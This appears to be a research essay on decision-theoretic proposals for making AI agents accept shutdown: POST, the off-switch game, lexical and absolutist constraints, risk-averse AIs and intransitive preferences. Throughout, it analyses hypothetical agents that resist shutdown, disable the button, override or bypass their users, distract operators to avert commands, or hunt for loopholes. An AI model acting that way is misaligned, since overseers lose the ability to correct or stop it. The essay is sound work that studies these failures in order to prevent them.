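In Thorstad's example, an agent lives for two steps, or five if it presses a button. It can collect only one coin in two steps, but two coins in five. An ordinary agent learns to press the button and collects two coins, while a DReST agent presses it half the time and averages 1.5. Both have perfect USEFULNESS, because each collects everything it can in the time it has. Thorstad then adds more coins that the agent can reach only in the longer life. If there were 100 coins to collect in that life, the ordinary agent would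 collect 100 and the DReST agent would average 50.5, but they would still have the same USEFULNESS.

An agent that picks between two lengths with equal probability can lose any number of coins, but on average it always collects at least half of what the best policy would collect. An agent that can only influence the odds can lose a larger share. The paperclip-maker with 2,000 paperclips at stake, for example, gave up almost nine-tenths of its expected output.

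Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that USEFULNESS differs from usefulness in the ordinary sense, which would be closer to the total number of coins. But scoring agents on that total would give the highest score to an agent that always chose the longer life, which is the preference the researchers want to remove. Thorstad reads this as a compromise on the third requirement of the shutdown problem, that the agent otherwise pursue its goals competently.

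A defender of POST can reply that the gridworld exaggerates the problem by letting the agent decide how long it will run. In most jobs people decide that, and they can leave an agent running if they want more work from it. On Thornley's account, a deployed agent doesn't choose at random and can still invest, so it performs worse only when delaying its own shutdown would let it do more good but would require giving something up.

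Suppose an agent is moving a company's records to a new system, and its session will end at five o'clock with the job almost done. A good human contractor would spend a minute asking for another hour, but a neutral agent wouldn't if the only effect were to make a later shutdown more likely. It would also have no reason of its own to spend effort checking whether a shutdown request was genuine, so an outsider could easily stop it. This is a practical concern, because when Biyani and colleagues hid fake shutdown requests in files that agents had to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped in 26 of 32 runs. Developers could train an agent to ask for extensions and check requests as part of its job, but they would be teaching it to influence its shutdown in some ways and not in others, a distinction that the simplicity of POST was supposed to make unnecessary.

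The performance loss in practice depends on how often useful work requires this kind of effort. Nobody has measured this. Cullen and colleagues score their agents only within each length and plan to measure total performance in future work.

Whether POST is worth the lost performance also depends on how agents would behave without it. If ordinary training already produces agents that stop when asked, POST gives up performance for very little benefit. The ShutdownMod results are some evidence that ordinary training does this, since most of the models complied more than 98% of the time when they could check who was asking. However, the requests interrupted routine programming tasks, where an agent had little to lose by stopping. POST is meant for an agent with bad goals and a strong reason to keep pursuing them, and such an agent might comply in every routine test.

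An agent that is indifferent to a longer life has no reason to resist being switched off, which protects people if its goals are bad. If its goals are good, the same indifference wastes whatever it could have achieved with the extra time. Thorstad, who is more optimistic about ordinary training, sees mostly the waste, while Thornley would accept some waste to be able to switch the agent off.

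## What happens when the broken axiom is independence or continuity?

POST is a plan to break completeness, but it leads to a violation of independence as well. An agent that satisfies Neutrality+ scores an option by adding up how good it is at each length of life, and ignores how likely each length is. Suppose that it can choose between X and Y in this table:

| Lottery | Short life | Long life | Score |
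|---|---|---|---|
| X | worth 1, probability 0.9 | worth 0, probability 0.1 | 1 |
| Y | worth 0, probability 0.1 | worth 1.5, probability 0.9 | 1.5 |
| Z | worth 0, probability 0.01 | worth 0, probability 0.99 | 0 |

The agent prefers Y. Suppose a fair coin now decides whether it gets the lottery it picked or Z. Since Z is the same in both cases, independence requires the agent to still prefer Y. If it picks X, its life will be short with probability 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.455. Of that, 0.45 comes from X, where a short life is worth 1, so short lives are worth 0.45/0.455 ≈ 0.99 on average. Long lives are worth nothing, so the score is 0.99. If the agent picks Y, its life will be long with probability 0.945, and long lives are worth (0.45 × 1.5)/0.945 ≈ 0.71 on average. Short lives are worth nothing, so the score is 0.71. The agent therefore prefers X, violating independence.

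The ranking flips because each part of the score is an average over lives of one length. Z consists almost entirely of worthless long lives, so it lowers the average for long lives and barely affects the average for short ones. An agent that multiplied each average by its probability would prefer Y both times, but it would then care about its chances of a long life, which POST is supposed to prevent.

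Independence is the only one of von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms that an observer could find a deployed agent violating. The agent's preferences are transitive and continuous, and they are complete over the choices it actually faces.

As a result, the agent can turn down free information. Suppose it can either choose between X and Y before the coin lands or wait, at no cost, and choose after seeing the result. It knows that if it waits and the choice still matters, it will pick Y. Judged from before the toss, that plan scores 0.71, while committing to X scores 0.99, so the agent refuses to wait. This probably does little to weaken the case for POST, because an agent that satisfies POST leaves the button alone whatever it knows about people's wishes. It could be more serious for a proposal that relies on an agent preferring to hear from people before it acts.

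### Why an uncertain robot would let people switch it off

The best-known proposal of that kind is Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game, from 2017. A robot is designed to maximise a human's utility but is uncertain what the human wants. It is considering an action that would give the human utility U, which may be negative. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, the human, who knows U, allows the action if U is at least 0 and switches the robot off otherwise.

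*Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (Neth, 2025) illustrates the game with an example from Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob assigns equal probability to every value of her utility from the hotel between −40 and 60, so booking it has an expected utility of 10. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice will approve, and in that case the hotel is worth 30 on average. Asking therefore has an expected utility of 0.6 × 30 = 18, so Rob asks.

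Rob would also ask if it were much more confident. If Alice's utility could be anything from −10 to 90, booking outright has an expected utility of 40, and asking has one of 0.9 × 45 = 40.5. In general, deferring to the human yields U when U is positive and 0 when it is negative, and

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

The left side is strictly greater whenever the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. The robot then has no reason to disable its off-switch, because people will use it only when carrying on would be worse than shutting down.

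Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this to a 1967 theorem by the statistician I. J. Good, which shows that an expected utility maximiser never expects to do worse by getting free information before it chooses. The agent could always ignore the information and do what it would have done anyway. It changes its choice only if the new one has a higher expected utility given what it has learned. The theorem assumes that learning affects only the agent's beliefs, that the agent is certain to update them by the standard rule (conditionalisation), and that it maximises expected utility.

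### Robots that would rather not ask

Neth argues that AI systems may not meet these assumptions, and that we may not want them to. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) reviews evidence that most people are somewhat risk-averse and so depart from expected utility maximisation. This suggests that an AI agent acting for them should be risk-averse too, though the paper leaves open whether this follows.

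Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory is one way to model such people. If an option yields the better of two outcomes with probability p, its value is

u(worse) + r(p) × [u(better) − u(worse)],

where r is a function that rises from 0 to 1 as p does. If r(p) = p, this is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², the agent is cautious, because a 50% chance of doing better counts for only a quarter of the improvement. When there are more than two outcomes, the theory starts from the worst and weights each step up by r of the probability of doing at least that well.

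An agent with r(p) = p² whose utility equals the number of dollars it gets values a 50% chance of $100 at $25, so it prefers a sure $40. Now suppose a coin toss gives it $100 on heads and whichever option it picked on tails. Picking the sure $40 gives it at least $40 and a 50% chance of $60 more, which is worth 40 + 0.25 × 60 = 55. Picking the gamble gives it a 75% chance of $100, which is worth 56.25, so it now prefers the gamble and violates independence.

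Risk-weighted maximisers sometimes prefer to avoid free information. Neth explains that they give special weight to the risk that evidence will mislead them. If Rob were such an agent, it might therefore have no incentive to learn what Alice wants, and it would then no longer be guaranteed to defer to her.

Neth doesn't work through the hotel example for a risk-weighted Rob, and the argument doesn't apply to the original game, where Alice knows exactly what the hotel is worth to her and always answers accordingly. Rob therefore can't receive misleading evidence. Whatever U is, deferring does at least as well as booking or doing nothing, and a risk-weighted agent never prefers an option that does no better in any case and worse in some. With r(p) = p² and a utility between −10 and 90, booking outright is worth about 23.3 to Rob and deferring about 24.3. The advantage of deferring is nearly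 twice as large as for an expected utility maximiser, because a cautious robot gives more weight to avoiding a bad booking.

Information aversion appears only when Alice's answers can be wrong. Suppose Rob is 90% sure she would gain 10 from the hotel, and thinks she would otherwise lose 10. Her answer is wrong 15% of the time, and after hearing it Rob decides for itself whether to book. Booking outright is worth −10 + 0.9² × 20 = 6.2. If Rob asks and Alice says no, it will be only about 61% sure that she would like the hotel, and it won't book. If Rob asks, Alice therefore gains 10 with probability 0.765, loses 10 with probability 0.015, and otherwise gets 0. That is worth about 5.6, so Rob does better by its own standards if it never asks.

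But an expected utility maximiser with the same beliefs would be no more obedient. It would be willing to ask Alice, which the other robot avoids, but if she said no it would book anyway, because a 61% chance of gaining 10 outweighs a 39% chance of losing 10.

The comparison comes out the same way whenever r is cautious and switching off has a fixed value. If a cautious robot would rather book outright than obey Alice, an expected utility maximiser would too. This is because obeying her, compared with booking regardless, replaces a gamble with a sure 0 each time she says no. If that doesn't lower expected utility, a cautious robot will accept it too, because it also reduces the risk. The cautious robot may still refuse to ask when an expected utility maximiser would ask and obey, but only by switching itself off, which makes it less useful but isn't a failure of control. This reasoning doesn't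 cover a robot that gives extra weight to the best outcomes, and it fails if switching off is itself a gamble, as it might be for an aircraft's autopilot.

### What deference really depends on

Neth's other argument is stronger, and it works even against a perfect expected utility maximiser. Return to the confident Rob, who thinks that Alice's utility is between −10 and 90, and suppose that she gives the wrong answer with probability ε. If Rob has to do what she says, asking has an expected utility of

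0.9(1 − ε) × 45 − 0.1ε × 5 = 40.5 − 41ε,

compared with 40 for booking outright. Rob therefore stops deferring once ε is above about 1.2%. For any error rate above zero, a sufficiently confident Rob won't defer.

Good's theorem still holds here, because a robot that defers does more than learn Alice's answer. It also gives up the option of booking the hotel after she says no. Her answer might be wrong because the connection is poor, she is lying, or she is deceiving herself. Developers could try to make Rob ignore these possibilities, but Neth replies that a useful assistant needs to understand human psychology accurately. Whether Rob defers then depends on its initial beliefs about Alice, which are presumably as hard to specify correctly as a goal. In a higher-stakes case, also from Russell, a robot has a plan to stop climate change that would permanently turn the sky orange. The robot won't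 ask people first if it is sure enough that they would approve.

Humans also lack information that AI systems have. Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, imagine an assistant that writes code to delete files from a user's computer. Only the user knows whether the computer runs version 1.0 or version 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows which version the code suits. Each combination is equally likely:

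| User's system | Code for 1.0 | Code for 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best by approving on version 2.0 and refusing on version 1.0, for an expected payoff of 1. If the assistant runs the 1.0 code without asking and asks only about the 2.0 code, the expected payoff rises to 1.75. The assistant and the user want exactly the same thing and both are rational, but under the best policy the assistant still bypasses the user half the time. Garber and colleagues prove that the assistant never needs to do this if the user already knows everything relevant that it knows. If the user knows less than that, giving them more information can make the assistant defer less.

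Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*, answer several of Neth's criticisms. They build human error into the robot's model of people. They also agree that independence is too strong an assumption about human preferences, and they let the robot learn from people's choices whether it holds. They argue that a person has no reason to lie to a robot that is trying to satisfy that person's preferences. In their model, a robot that is certain what a human wants never defers to someone who makes mistakes, and an uncertain robot does so only in some cases, so uncertainty is necessary for deference but not sufficient. Their assumptions improve on the original ones, but Neth's main conclusion still holds.

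A designer therefore gains little by breaking independence in the off-switch game. A cautious robot may tolerate more errors before it overrides people, but it can still override them.

### Putting the shutdown command above everything else

Breaking continuity could provide a firmer safeguard. A designer might want an agent to treat ignoring a shutdown command as so bad that no amount of useful work would justify even the smallest chance of it.

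An agent that discovers facts could obey a shutdown command after finding 10 facts (A), obey after finding 9 (B), or ignore the command and find a million (C). If obedience has lexical priority, the agent compares options by obedience first and by facts only to break ties, so it prefers A to B and B to C. Continuity requires that some gamble between A and C, with a small enough chance of C, be better than B. No such gamble exists for this agent, because any chance of C makes it less certain to obey. Its preferences can still satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence.

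Benavoli and colleagues arrive at lexical priority by asking what goes wrong with a simpler design. They want a robot that never blocks a shutdown when the human asks for one and never causes one when the human doesn't. They also assume that its preferences about shutting down don't depend on which task it is doing, or the reverse. This assumption implies that its utility is a sum of two parts, one for the task and one for whether it shuts down. The requirements can then hold for every task only if the second part depends on what the human has said. One solution is to add a bonus γ for doing as instructed to the value of the task, v:

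| Human's instruction | Robot stays on | Robot shuts down |
|---|---|---|
| "Stay on" | v + γ | v |
| "Shut down" | v | v + γ |

The bonus has to be greater than anything the robot could gain by disobeying. Suppose ignoring the command would let it finish its remaining tasks, each worth 10. A bonus of 25 is enough if there are two tasks left, but not if there are three. Since the number of tasks has no limit, no finite bonus is always enough. An infinite bonus would make the robot useless, because infinity plus 5 equals infinity plus 10, so it couldn't tell good work from bad.

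Benavoli and colleagues therefore replace the single number with a pair. The first number is 1 if the robot follows the shutdown instruction and 0 if it doesn't, and the second is the total value of its tasks. The robot ranks its options by the first number and uses the second only to break ties. Utilities of this kind are called non-Archimedean. With ordinary numbers, enough small amounts add up to more than any large one, but here no number of completed tasks can make up for disobeying the instruction.

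They also show why a robot might not learn this priority from examples of human preferences. If the examples don't record what the human had asked for, the robot will learn whichever preference is more common, shutting down or staying on, and apply it in every case. If the examples record the request but are too few, the robot may learn the right pattern only for some tasks. Benavoli and colleagues would rather build in the top level and have the robot learn only the value of tasks. But nobody can write a utility function into a language model by hand, and they leave implementation to future work.

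Their model also assumes that the robot can obey or defy the human's instruction but can't influence what it will be. Soares and colleagues showed that an obedient agent can go wrong when it does have that influence. A robot with the paired utility gets a 1 for following either instruction, to stay on or to shut down, so at the top level it is indifferent between them. But if it can do more work when nobody tells it to stop, the second level gives it a reason to keep people from wanting to stop it.

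### Absolute constraints

*Absolutist AI* (Barrington, 2023) had already proposed a broader set of priorities that would cover this. An absolutist agent has duties that no amount of value can outweigh, just as some moral theories hold that no number of cured headaches could justify a killing. The agent may prefer that nobody press its shutdown button, but it has a duty to comply if someone does and a separate duty not to interfere with anyone pressing it.

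Barrington gives several reasons for building such agents. If an AI concludes that killing millions of people would be for the best, it is far more likely that its goals are wrong than that people would want this, so a ban should improve its behaviour. A ban would also stop an AI from replacing humanity with beings that turn resources into happiness more efficiently, even if the AI had calculated the benefits correctly. A system that learns by trying new actions could keep experimenting after release without trying the disastrous ones. Its designers also wouldn't have to balance rewards to make it exactly indifferent to whether anyone presses the button, which was the difficulty with Armstrong's approach.

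An agent with a duty not to tamper breaks one of the conditions in Thornley's theorems, indifference to button manipulation. Giving the duty absolute priority answers Thornley's worry that a trained aversion to tampering might be too weak, because no opportunity can outweigh the duty. It doesn't ensure that the aversion covers every method of tampering. Barrington accepts that the agent will look for loopholes, so its designers have to state the duties precisely and train them in properly.

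### When tiny risks decide everything

Absolute priorities have a well-known problem with risk. Benavoli and colleagues point out that driving a car always carries some chance of killing someone. A robot that puts "do not kill" above everything else might therefore refuse to drive to get coffee.

They think shutdown is easier to handle. "Shut down when told" is a clear instruction, and engineers already know how to manage the consequences, for instance by having a qualified pilot on hand when an autopilot switches off. This reply addresses vague instructions and the harm a shutdown might do, but small probabilities remain a problem. Their robot chooses whether to obey, whereas a real one can only make it more or less likely that it will receive and carry out a future command.

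Suppose one plan finishes the day's work and gives the robot a 99.9999% chance of obeying any shutdown command. Another plan has the robot spend the whole day checking its wiring, which raises the chance to 99.99991%. A robot that gives obedience lexical priority will choose to check its wiring. It would be very safe but nearly useless, because the value of its tasks would affect its choice only when plans tied exactly on the probability of obedience, which is rare.

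Barrington's solution is to round the expected seriousness of the breaches of duty that an action might lead to. The agent rounds to the nearest multiple of some number and lets the value of the outcomes break ties. Suppose killing one person counts as −1 and the agent rounds to the nearest 0.1. A drive to the supermarket with a one-in-ten-million chance of killing someone rounds to 0, so the agent may go if the trip is worthwhile.

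Rounding the expected total reduces a one-in-a-million chance of killing one person to 0, but the same chance of killing a billion people has an expected value of −1,000 and remains forbidden. A simpler rule that ignored all sufficiently small probabilities would treat the two cases alike.

With rounding, the agent mostly satisfies continuity again, since a small enough chance of a breach no longer matters, but it now breaks independence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie points a revolver with 100 chambers at Amber, knowing that exactly one is loaded. If the loaded chamber is in line, pulling the trigger will kill her, but many other people will die if he doesn't pull it. If an empty chamber is in line, pulling the trigger only frightens her, and nothing happens if he doesn't. Ronnie has an absolute duty not to kill but no duty to save lives.

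If Ronnie knew that the loaded chamber was in line, he would have to refrain, because no number of lives could justify killing Amber. If he knew that it wasn't, he should still refrain, because scaring her would be pointless. But he doesn't know, and a 1% chance of killing her rounds to 0, so he ought to pull the trigger if enough other lives are at stake. This violates the sure-thing principle, a close relative of independence, because he would refrain if he knew either answer. Barrington replies that the choice makes sense by an absolutist's standards, because Ronnie's uncertainty removes the duty but leaves the possible benefit.

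An agent could also split a forbidden risk into permitted pieces. If it rounds a 1% chance of killing someone down to 0, it could take a hundred separate risks of that size, which together would have about a 63% chance of causing at least one death. Barrington suggests rounding more finely as the agent takes more risks. That might work for a single agent that keeps a record of its risks. A company running thousands of copies of the same model would need a shared record, or the copies could together take a risk that none of them would be allowed to take alone.

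Barrington sketches two ways to train an absolutist agent. The first uses a reward function that penalises unacceptable risks even when they turn out well. For example, a medical AI would be penalised for prescribing a painkiller with a 50% chance of killing the patient, even if the patient survived and felt better. The second splits the system into a maximiser that proposes actions and a vetoer that blocks any that are too likely to breach a duty. Barrington expects the maximiser to stop proposing what the vetoer blocks. The maximiser might also learn to propose harmful actions that the vetoer fails to recognise.

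### Risk aversion that keeps the axioms

The argument against a finite bonus for obedience assumes that the value of completed tasks can grow without limit. If their total value could never exceed 25, a bonus of 26 would always be enough, and the agent could satisfy continuity. A one-in-a-million difference in the chance of obeying would then be worth almost nothing, so the agent wouldn't spend all its time checking its wiring.

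A proposal to train risk-averse AI systems uses a similar ceiling. Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), which Thornley wrote with the philosopher William MacAskill, recommends that companies train AI systems to treat money, computing power and other resources as having diminishing value. Its running example is the utility function

u(w) = 1 − e^(−0.01w),

where w is the AI's wealth in dollars. Utility rises quickly at first and never exceeds 1. Like the risk-weighted agent, this AI would take $40 for sure over a 50% chance of $100, because u($40) ≈ 0.330 and half of u($100) is about 0.316.

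The two agents choose differently when a coin toss gives each of them a 50% chance of $100 whatever it picks. The risk-weighted agent switches to the gamble, but this AI still picks the $40, which has an expected utility of about 0.481 against the gamble's 0.474. It is risk-averse because each extra dollar is worth less to it, but it weights probabilities in the ordinary way, so it is an expected utility maximiser that satisfies all four axioms. A reply to readers in Forethought's newsletter draws the same contrast with the researcher Scott Garrabrant's "geometric rationality", which it treats as rejecting independence.

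The aim is to make it cheap to pay a misaligned AI not to rebel. Suppose an AI thinks it has a 50% chance of taking over the universe. If it values resources in proportion to their amount, people would have to offer it more than half the universe. With the utility function above, rebellion is worth at most 0.5 to it, however much it would win. If it thinks there is a 51% chance that people will keep their promises, an offer of $394 is enough, since 0.51 × u($394) is slightly more than 0.5. Paid over time, that is about 10 cents a day.

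Forethought prefers this kind of risk aversion to Buchak's partly because it satisfies the axioms. An AI that satisfies them isn't vulnerable to the usual money pumps, so it has less reason to abandon its preferences. The function also makes the AI's choices independent of its existing wealth. Trainers can therefore tell which choice to reward without knowing what the AI thinks it owns, and the AI won't become more willing to take risks as it gets richer.

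The proposal doesn't solve the shutdown problem, because a risk-averse AI can still prefer to stay on. It gives the AI a reason to cooperate only while the AI thinks payment is more likely than a successful rebellion, and Forethought accepts that an extremely powerful AI might not think so. An AI can also be too risk-averse. If it cares only about getting something, however little, it would rather steal $10 with a 99% chance of success than work for a 51% chance of $394.

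Unlike lexical priorities and absolute constraints, this disposition has already been trained into language models. In *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models* (2026), Kristina Zhang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-8B to make risk-averse choices when little was at stake. They wanted to know whether it would do the same when the stakes were astronomical, since nobody can train an AI on real chances to take over the world. According to Forethought, the risk aversion carried over substantially but imperfectly.

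Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, tried a less direct method on four models from the Qwen and Gemma families. They wrote a short "constitution" in the first person, with statements such as "I am risk-averse, not timid", and gave it to a copy of each model as an instruction. They then trained the original model to respond as the instructed copy would, using open-ended situations that never took the form of a menu of gambles with numerical odds. The test did take that form. In one question, a model with $70,000 in the bank chose between two gambles:

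- an 86% chance of gaining $28,000 and a 14% chance of losing everything
- a 78% chance of gaining $890,000 and a 22% chance of losing everything

The target utility function favours the safer gamble, despite its much smaller prize.

All four models became more risk-averse, and the Gemma models changed much more than the Qwen models. Dhoot and colleagues also varied the format, for example by replacing the numbers with words such as "likely" or having the model act through a tool. Here, the best-trained Qwen models made the target choice 90% and 95% of the time, compared with 46% to 57% for models trained directly on gambles. With Gemma, the models trained on gambles did as well or better. As a side effect, the larger Gemma model turned down good bets in every question that tested whether it had learned the right degree of caution, and all four models became more inclined toward immediate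 rewards.

A high score on this test doesn't show which kind of risk aversion a model has learned, because a risk-weighted agent that is cautious enough could make many of the same choices. A tester could find out by adding the same side prize to both gambles and checking whether the model's choice changes, as in the coin-toss example. If the choice changes, the model has the kind that breaks independence, and Forethought's argument for its stability doesn't apply.

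Developers who want either kind will probably have to train it deliberately. *Benchmarking AI risk behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna et al., 2026) found that recent models are closer to risk-neutral than older ones because they more often calculate the expected value. GPT-4.1 valued a 50% chance of 20 tokens at about 7.6 tokens, while GPT-5.6 was close to risk-neutral. Claude Opus 5 was an exception. It was more cautious than the other leading models, and its choices depended more on what was at stake.

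## What happens when the broken axiom is transitivity, menu-independence or regularity?

Nobody appears to have published a plan to make an AI system safer by training it to break transitivity or regularity. Thornley lists transitivity, but not regularity, among the conditions of the shutdown theorems, and hasn't developed a way to use a violation of transitivity. Menu-independence has received more attention because Armstrong's indifferent agents break it, but those agents still tamper with the shutdown button in some cases. Any analysis of what these violations would do therefore has to rely on small invented examples and on economists' research into human choices.

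### A cycle that includes resistance

Suppose that an operator tells an agent to stop in the middle of a job. The agent can comply, it can ignore the operator and go on working, or it can resist by disabling the shutdown button. A designer might hope to block resistance with a cycle:

comply ≻ work, work ≻ resist, resist ≻ comply.

A developer could build such an agent by having three components vote. If they ranked the options comply–work–resist, work–resist–comply and resist–comply–work, each preference in the cycle would win by two votes to one. The Marquis de Condorcet described such voting cycles in 1785.

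If this agent can only work or resist, it keeps working, and if it can only work or comply, it complies. But an operator who wants to be sure the job ends might also revoke the agent's access to its tools. The agent can then only comply or resist, and it resists.

When all three options are available, each is worse than one of the others. Thornley's Maximality condition forbids choosing an option if the agent prefers another available one, so it rules out all three. The agent needs some further rule, and what it does depends on that rule. If it picks at random, it resists a third of the time. If it compares two options, keeps one, and then compares that one with the third, the outcome depends on the order:

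| Option that comes last | Agent that takes each comparison on its own | Agent that plans ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Comply | Complies | Resists |
| Resist | Resists | Works |
| Work | Works | Complies |

An agent that takes each comparison on its own always ends up with the last option. When complying comes last, it first picks work over resist and then comply over work. An agent that plans ahead works out that keeping "work" at the first step would lead it to comply, while keeping "resist" would lead it to resist. It prefers resisting to complying, so it keeps "resist". If an operator chose the order that makes the first agent comply and used it on the agent that plans ahead, that agent would disable the button. Whoever controls the order can get any of the three outcomes, and the agent may have some control over which possibilities it considers first.

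Any cycle that includes complying has this problem, because it also includes an option the agent prefers to complying. The agent will choose that option when those two are the only ones available. If the agent prefers nothing to complying, it will comply, but then complying isn't part of any cycle, so the agent's compliance doesn't depend on one.

Transitivity can also fail in a milder way. An agent might choose at random between complying and working, and between working and resisting, but reliably choose complying over resisting. The ice cream customer chooses in the same way. Under the behavioural definitions, this pattern counts as a preferential gap, so a proposal to train it belongs with the proposals to break completeness.

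Testers could easily miss a cycle, because some methods for learning preferences need fewer questions by assuming that preferences contain no cycles. *A Statistical Case Against Empirical Human-AI Alignment* (2025) describes one such method, which forms the "transitive hull" of the answers after each question by adding every preference that transitivity implies. Once the agent had revealed that it prefers complying to working and working to resisting, testers using this method would infer that it prefers complying to resisting. They would never ask about the one pair in which the agent disables the button. The paper is about human preferences, and it argues that people's intransitive choices often reflect limited comprehension, so an AI that copied them would imitate people's oversights instead of pursuing their interests.

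Random choice makes cycles even harder to identify. Fosgerau and Rehbeck (2023), in *Nontransitive Preferences and Stochastic Rationalizability*, consider agents whose liking for each option depends on what else is available, and who choose each option in proportion to how strongly they like it. They assume that this strength varies continuously, and that making an option better never makes the agent less likely to choose it (the exact condition is somewhat stronger). The agent's choice probabilities then match those of an agent that gives every option a fixed value and likes to randomise. Researchers can't tell the two agents apart from their choices alone, so Fosgerau and Rehbeck suggest using evidence such as decision times or brain imaging. For an AI system, researchers might look at its internal activity instead.

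### The guest who leaves the last apple

The economist Amartya Sen gave a well-known example of a reasonable person who violates menu-independence. A dinner guest who can take the last apple in the basket or nothing politely takes nothing. If the basket holds two apples, the same guest takes one. Adding the second apple reverses the guest's ranking of taking the first apple and taking nothing. This also breaks the Chernoff axiom, because the guest takes an apple from the larger menu that they would refuse if it were the only one. *Internal Consistency of Choice* (Sen, 1993) argues that nobody can determine whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms.

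A shutdown command could affect an agent the way the second apple affects the guest. Without a command, the agent can keep working or stop, and it keeps working. When an operator commands it to stop, the agent also gains the option of asking the operator for confirmation, and it now ranks stopping above working. If "working" and "stopping" are the same options as before, this agent violates menu-independence.

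Redescribing the options makes the agent consistent again. Working undisturbed and working in defiance of a command are arguably different outcomes, and so are stopping unprompted and stopping when told to. A single ranking then fits the agent's choices between working and stopping, for example with these utilities:

| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Working with no command | 3 |
| Stopping when told to | 2 |
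| Stopping unprompted | 1 |
| Working despite a command | 0 |

This passes Gustafsson's test for splitting an outcome in two, since it is rational to care whether one is defying somebody. Thorstad uses the same method by making the shutdown request part of the trajectory, and does not challenge menu-independence itself. Benavoli and colleagues also attach the shutdown instruction to every act their robot can choose.

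After the redescription, the agent no longer violates menu-independence and can also satisfy all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. It may still break indifference to button manipulation, as Thorstad's agents do, but that condition concerns what an agent cares about. Any safety would then come from the agent valuing obedience, not from inconsistency in its choices.

The redescription also makes it easier to see why the agent might try to prevent a command. The agent's choices after a command show that it prefers stopping to disobeying, and its choices without one show that it prefers working to stopping unprompted. They don't show whether it prefers working without a command to stopping when told to, because those two outcomes never appear on the same menu. That preference affects its behaviour only when it can influence whether a command arrives. With the utilities in the table,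 the agent prefers to receive no command, so it has an incentive to distract the operator, like the agent in Soares and colleagues' model that misleads its programmers. A guest who would never take the last apple may have a similar incentive to reach the basket while two are left.

A designer could remove this incentive by making the two outcomes exactly equal in utility, but this is Armstrong's utility indifference and has the same problems.

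Bossert and Suzumura (2008), in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, explain the guest's choice as rational without redescribing the options. They add a list of prohibitions, each pairing a menu with an option that the chooser may not take from it. A choice then counts as rational if it is at least as good as every permitted option, even if a forbidden option is better. On this account, the guest always prefers an apple to nothing, but a norm forbids taking the last one from the basket. If the list is empty, the theory is the same as the standard one.

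An agent of this kind would always prefer working to stopping, but a norm would forbid it to work after a command to stop. This resembles Barrington's absolute duties and has a similar weakness. Someone has to specify which menus the prohibition covers, and an agent that still prefers to work has a reason to look for a menu they left out.

In another of Sen's examples, a new option gives the chooser information. Someone accepts an invitation to tea from a distant acquaintance but stays home if the acquaintance offers cocaine as well. Bossert and Suzumura explain this by distinguishing the items on a menu from their consequences. The guest likes tea in a drug-free house best, then staying home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine. Before hearing about the cocaine, the guest thinks that accepting could lead to either kind of house. Afterwards, it can lead only to the worse kind, so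 the guest stays home, even though their ranking of the consequences hasn't changed.

An agent might stop when commanded because it treats the command as evidence that its work is doing harm. In ordinary tests it would behave just like an agent that values obedience or one that follows a prohibition. But if it believed the command was a mistake, it would carry on, much as Neth's confident robot books the hotel without asking, while the other two agents would stop. Sen's argument therefore matters in practice, because developers need to know why an agent stops in order to predict when it won't. They could find out more by sending it commands that obviously rest on an error and by giving it opportunities to avoid receiving commands.

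### Decoys and deliberate coin tosses

Regularity requires that adding a new option never makes an existing one more likely to be chosen, and the decoy effect is its best-known violation. Suppose a tenant is choosing between a cheap flat far from work and an expensive one nearby. The landlord then offers a third flat that is slightly farther from work than the cheap one and costs slightly more. It is worse than the cheap flat in both respects, but it still costs less than the nearby one. Almost nobody should want it, but experiments on choices like this have found that adding such an option makes people more likely to choose the one it is clearly worse than, which here is the cheap flat. The less attractive pen had the same effect.

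People can also break regularity without being influenced by irrelevant comparisons. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and colleagues (2019), in *Deliberately Stochastic*, model people who randomise on purpose because they prefer a mixture of options to any single one. Agranov and Ortoleva (2017), in *Stochastic choice and preferences*, found evidence of this when they asked participants the same question three times in a row. A large majority gave varying answers, even though they knew the question was being repeated. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues also cite data on applicants to German universities, who submit several rankings at once, knowing that only one will be chosen at random to count. Many applicants submit rankings that contradict each other.

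This can break regularity when, for example, a cook has to serve two diners the same dish. Dish P would score 9 with the first diner and 1 with the second, dish Q would score 1 and 9, and dish R would score 4.5 with both. The cook doesn't want to neglect either diner, so tries to maximise the product of their expected scores.

- If P, Q and R are all available, the cook does best by tossing a coin between P and Q. Each diner then has an expected score of 5, and the product is 25. The chance of P is 1/2.
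- If only P and R are available, the cook does best by making R most of the time and P one time in seven. The product is then about 20.6.

Adding Q to a menu of P and R therefore raises the chance of P from 1/7 to 1/2. P is much more useful to the cook when Q is available to balance it. Regularity doesn't allow for this, because it assumes that an option's attractiveness doesn't depend on the other options.

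Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues prove that, in the continuous version of their model, an agent violates regularity on some menu if and only if there are two options between which it keeps randomising even when either one gets slightly worse. This condition is very close to the test that distinguishes a preferential gap from indifference, but the agents in the model have complete and transitive preferences over lotteries. So an AI system that still chooses at random after one option gets worse might be randomising deliberately and not have a preferential gap. Checking for regularity could help, because a deliberate randomiser must violate it on some menu, whereas an agent with gaps doesn't have to.

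The model can't produce the decoy effect, because an option that is worse than another in every respect never belongs in the best mixture. Agranov, Healy and Nielsen found that most models that attribute randomising to people's preferences don't fit their experimental results. The model also predicts more violations than some experiments find. *Normative Ceilings and Stochastic Giving* (Hashidate and Yoshihara, 2026) discusses an experiment in which 104 people assigned probabilities to different ways of dividing $10 with someone else. Only 17% never randomised, but 58% satisfied regularity.

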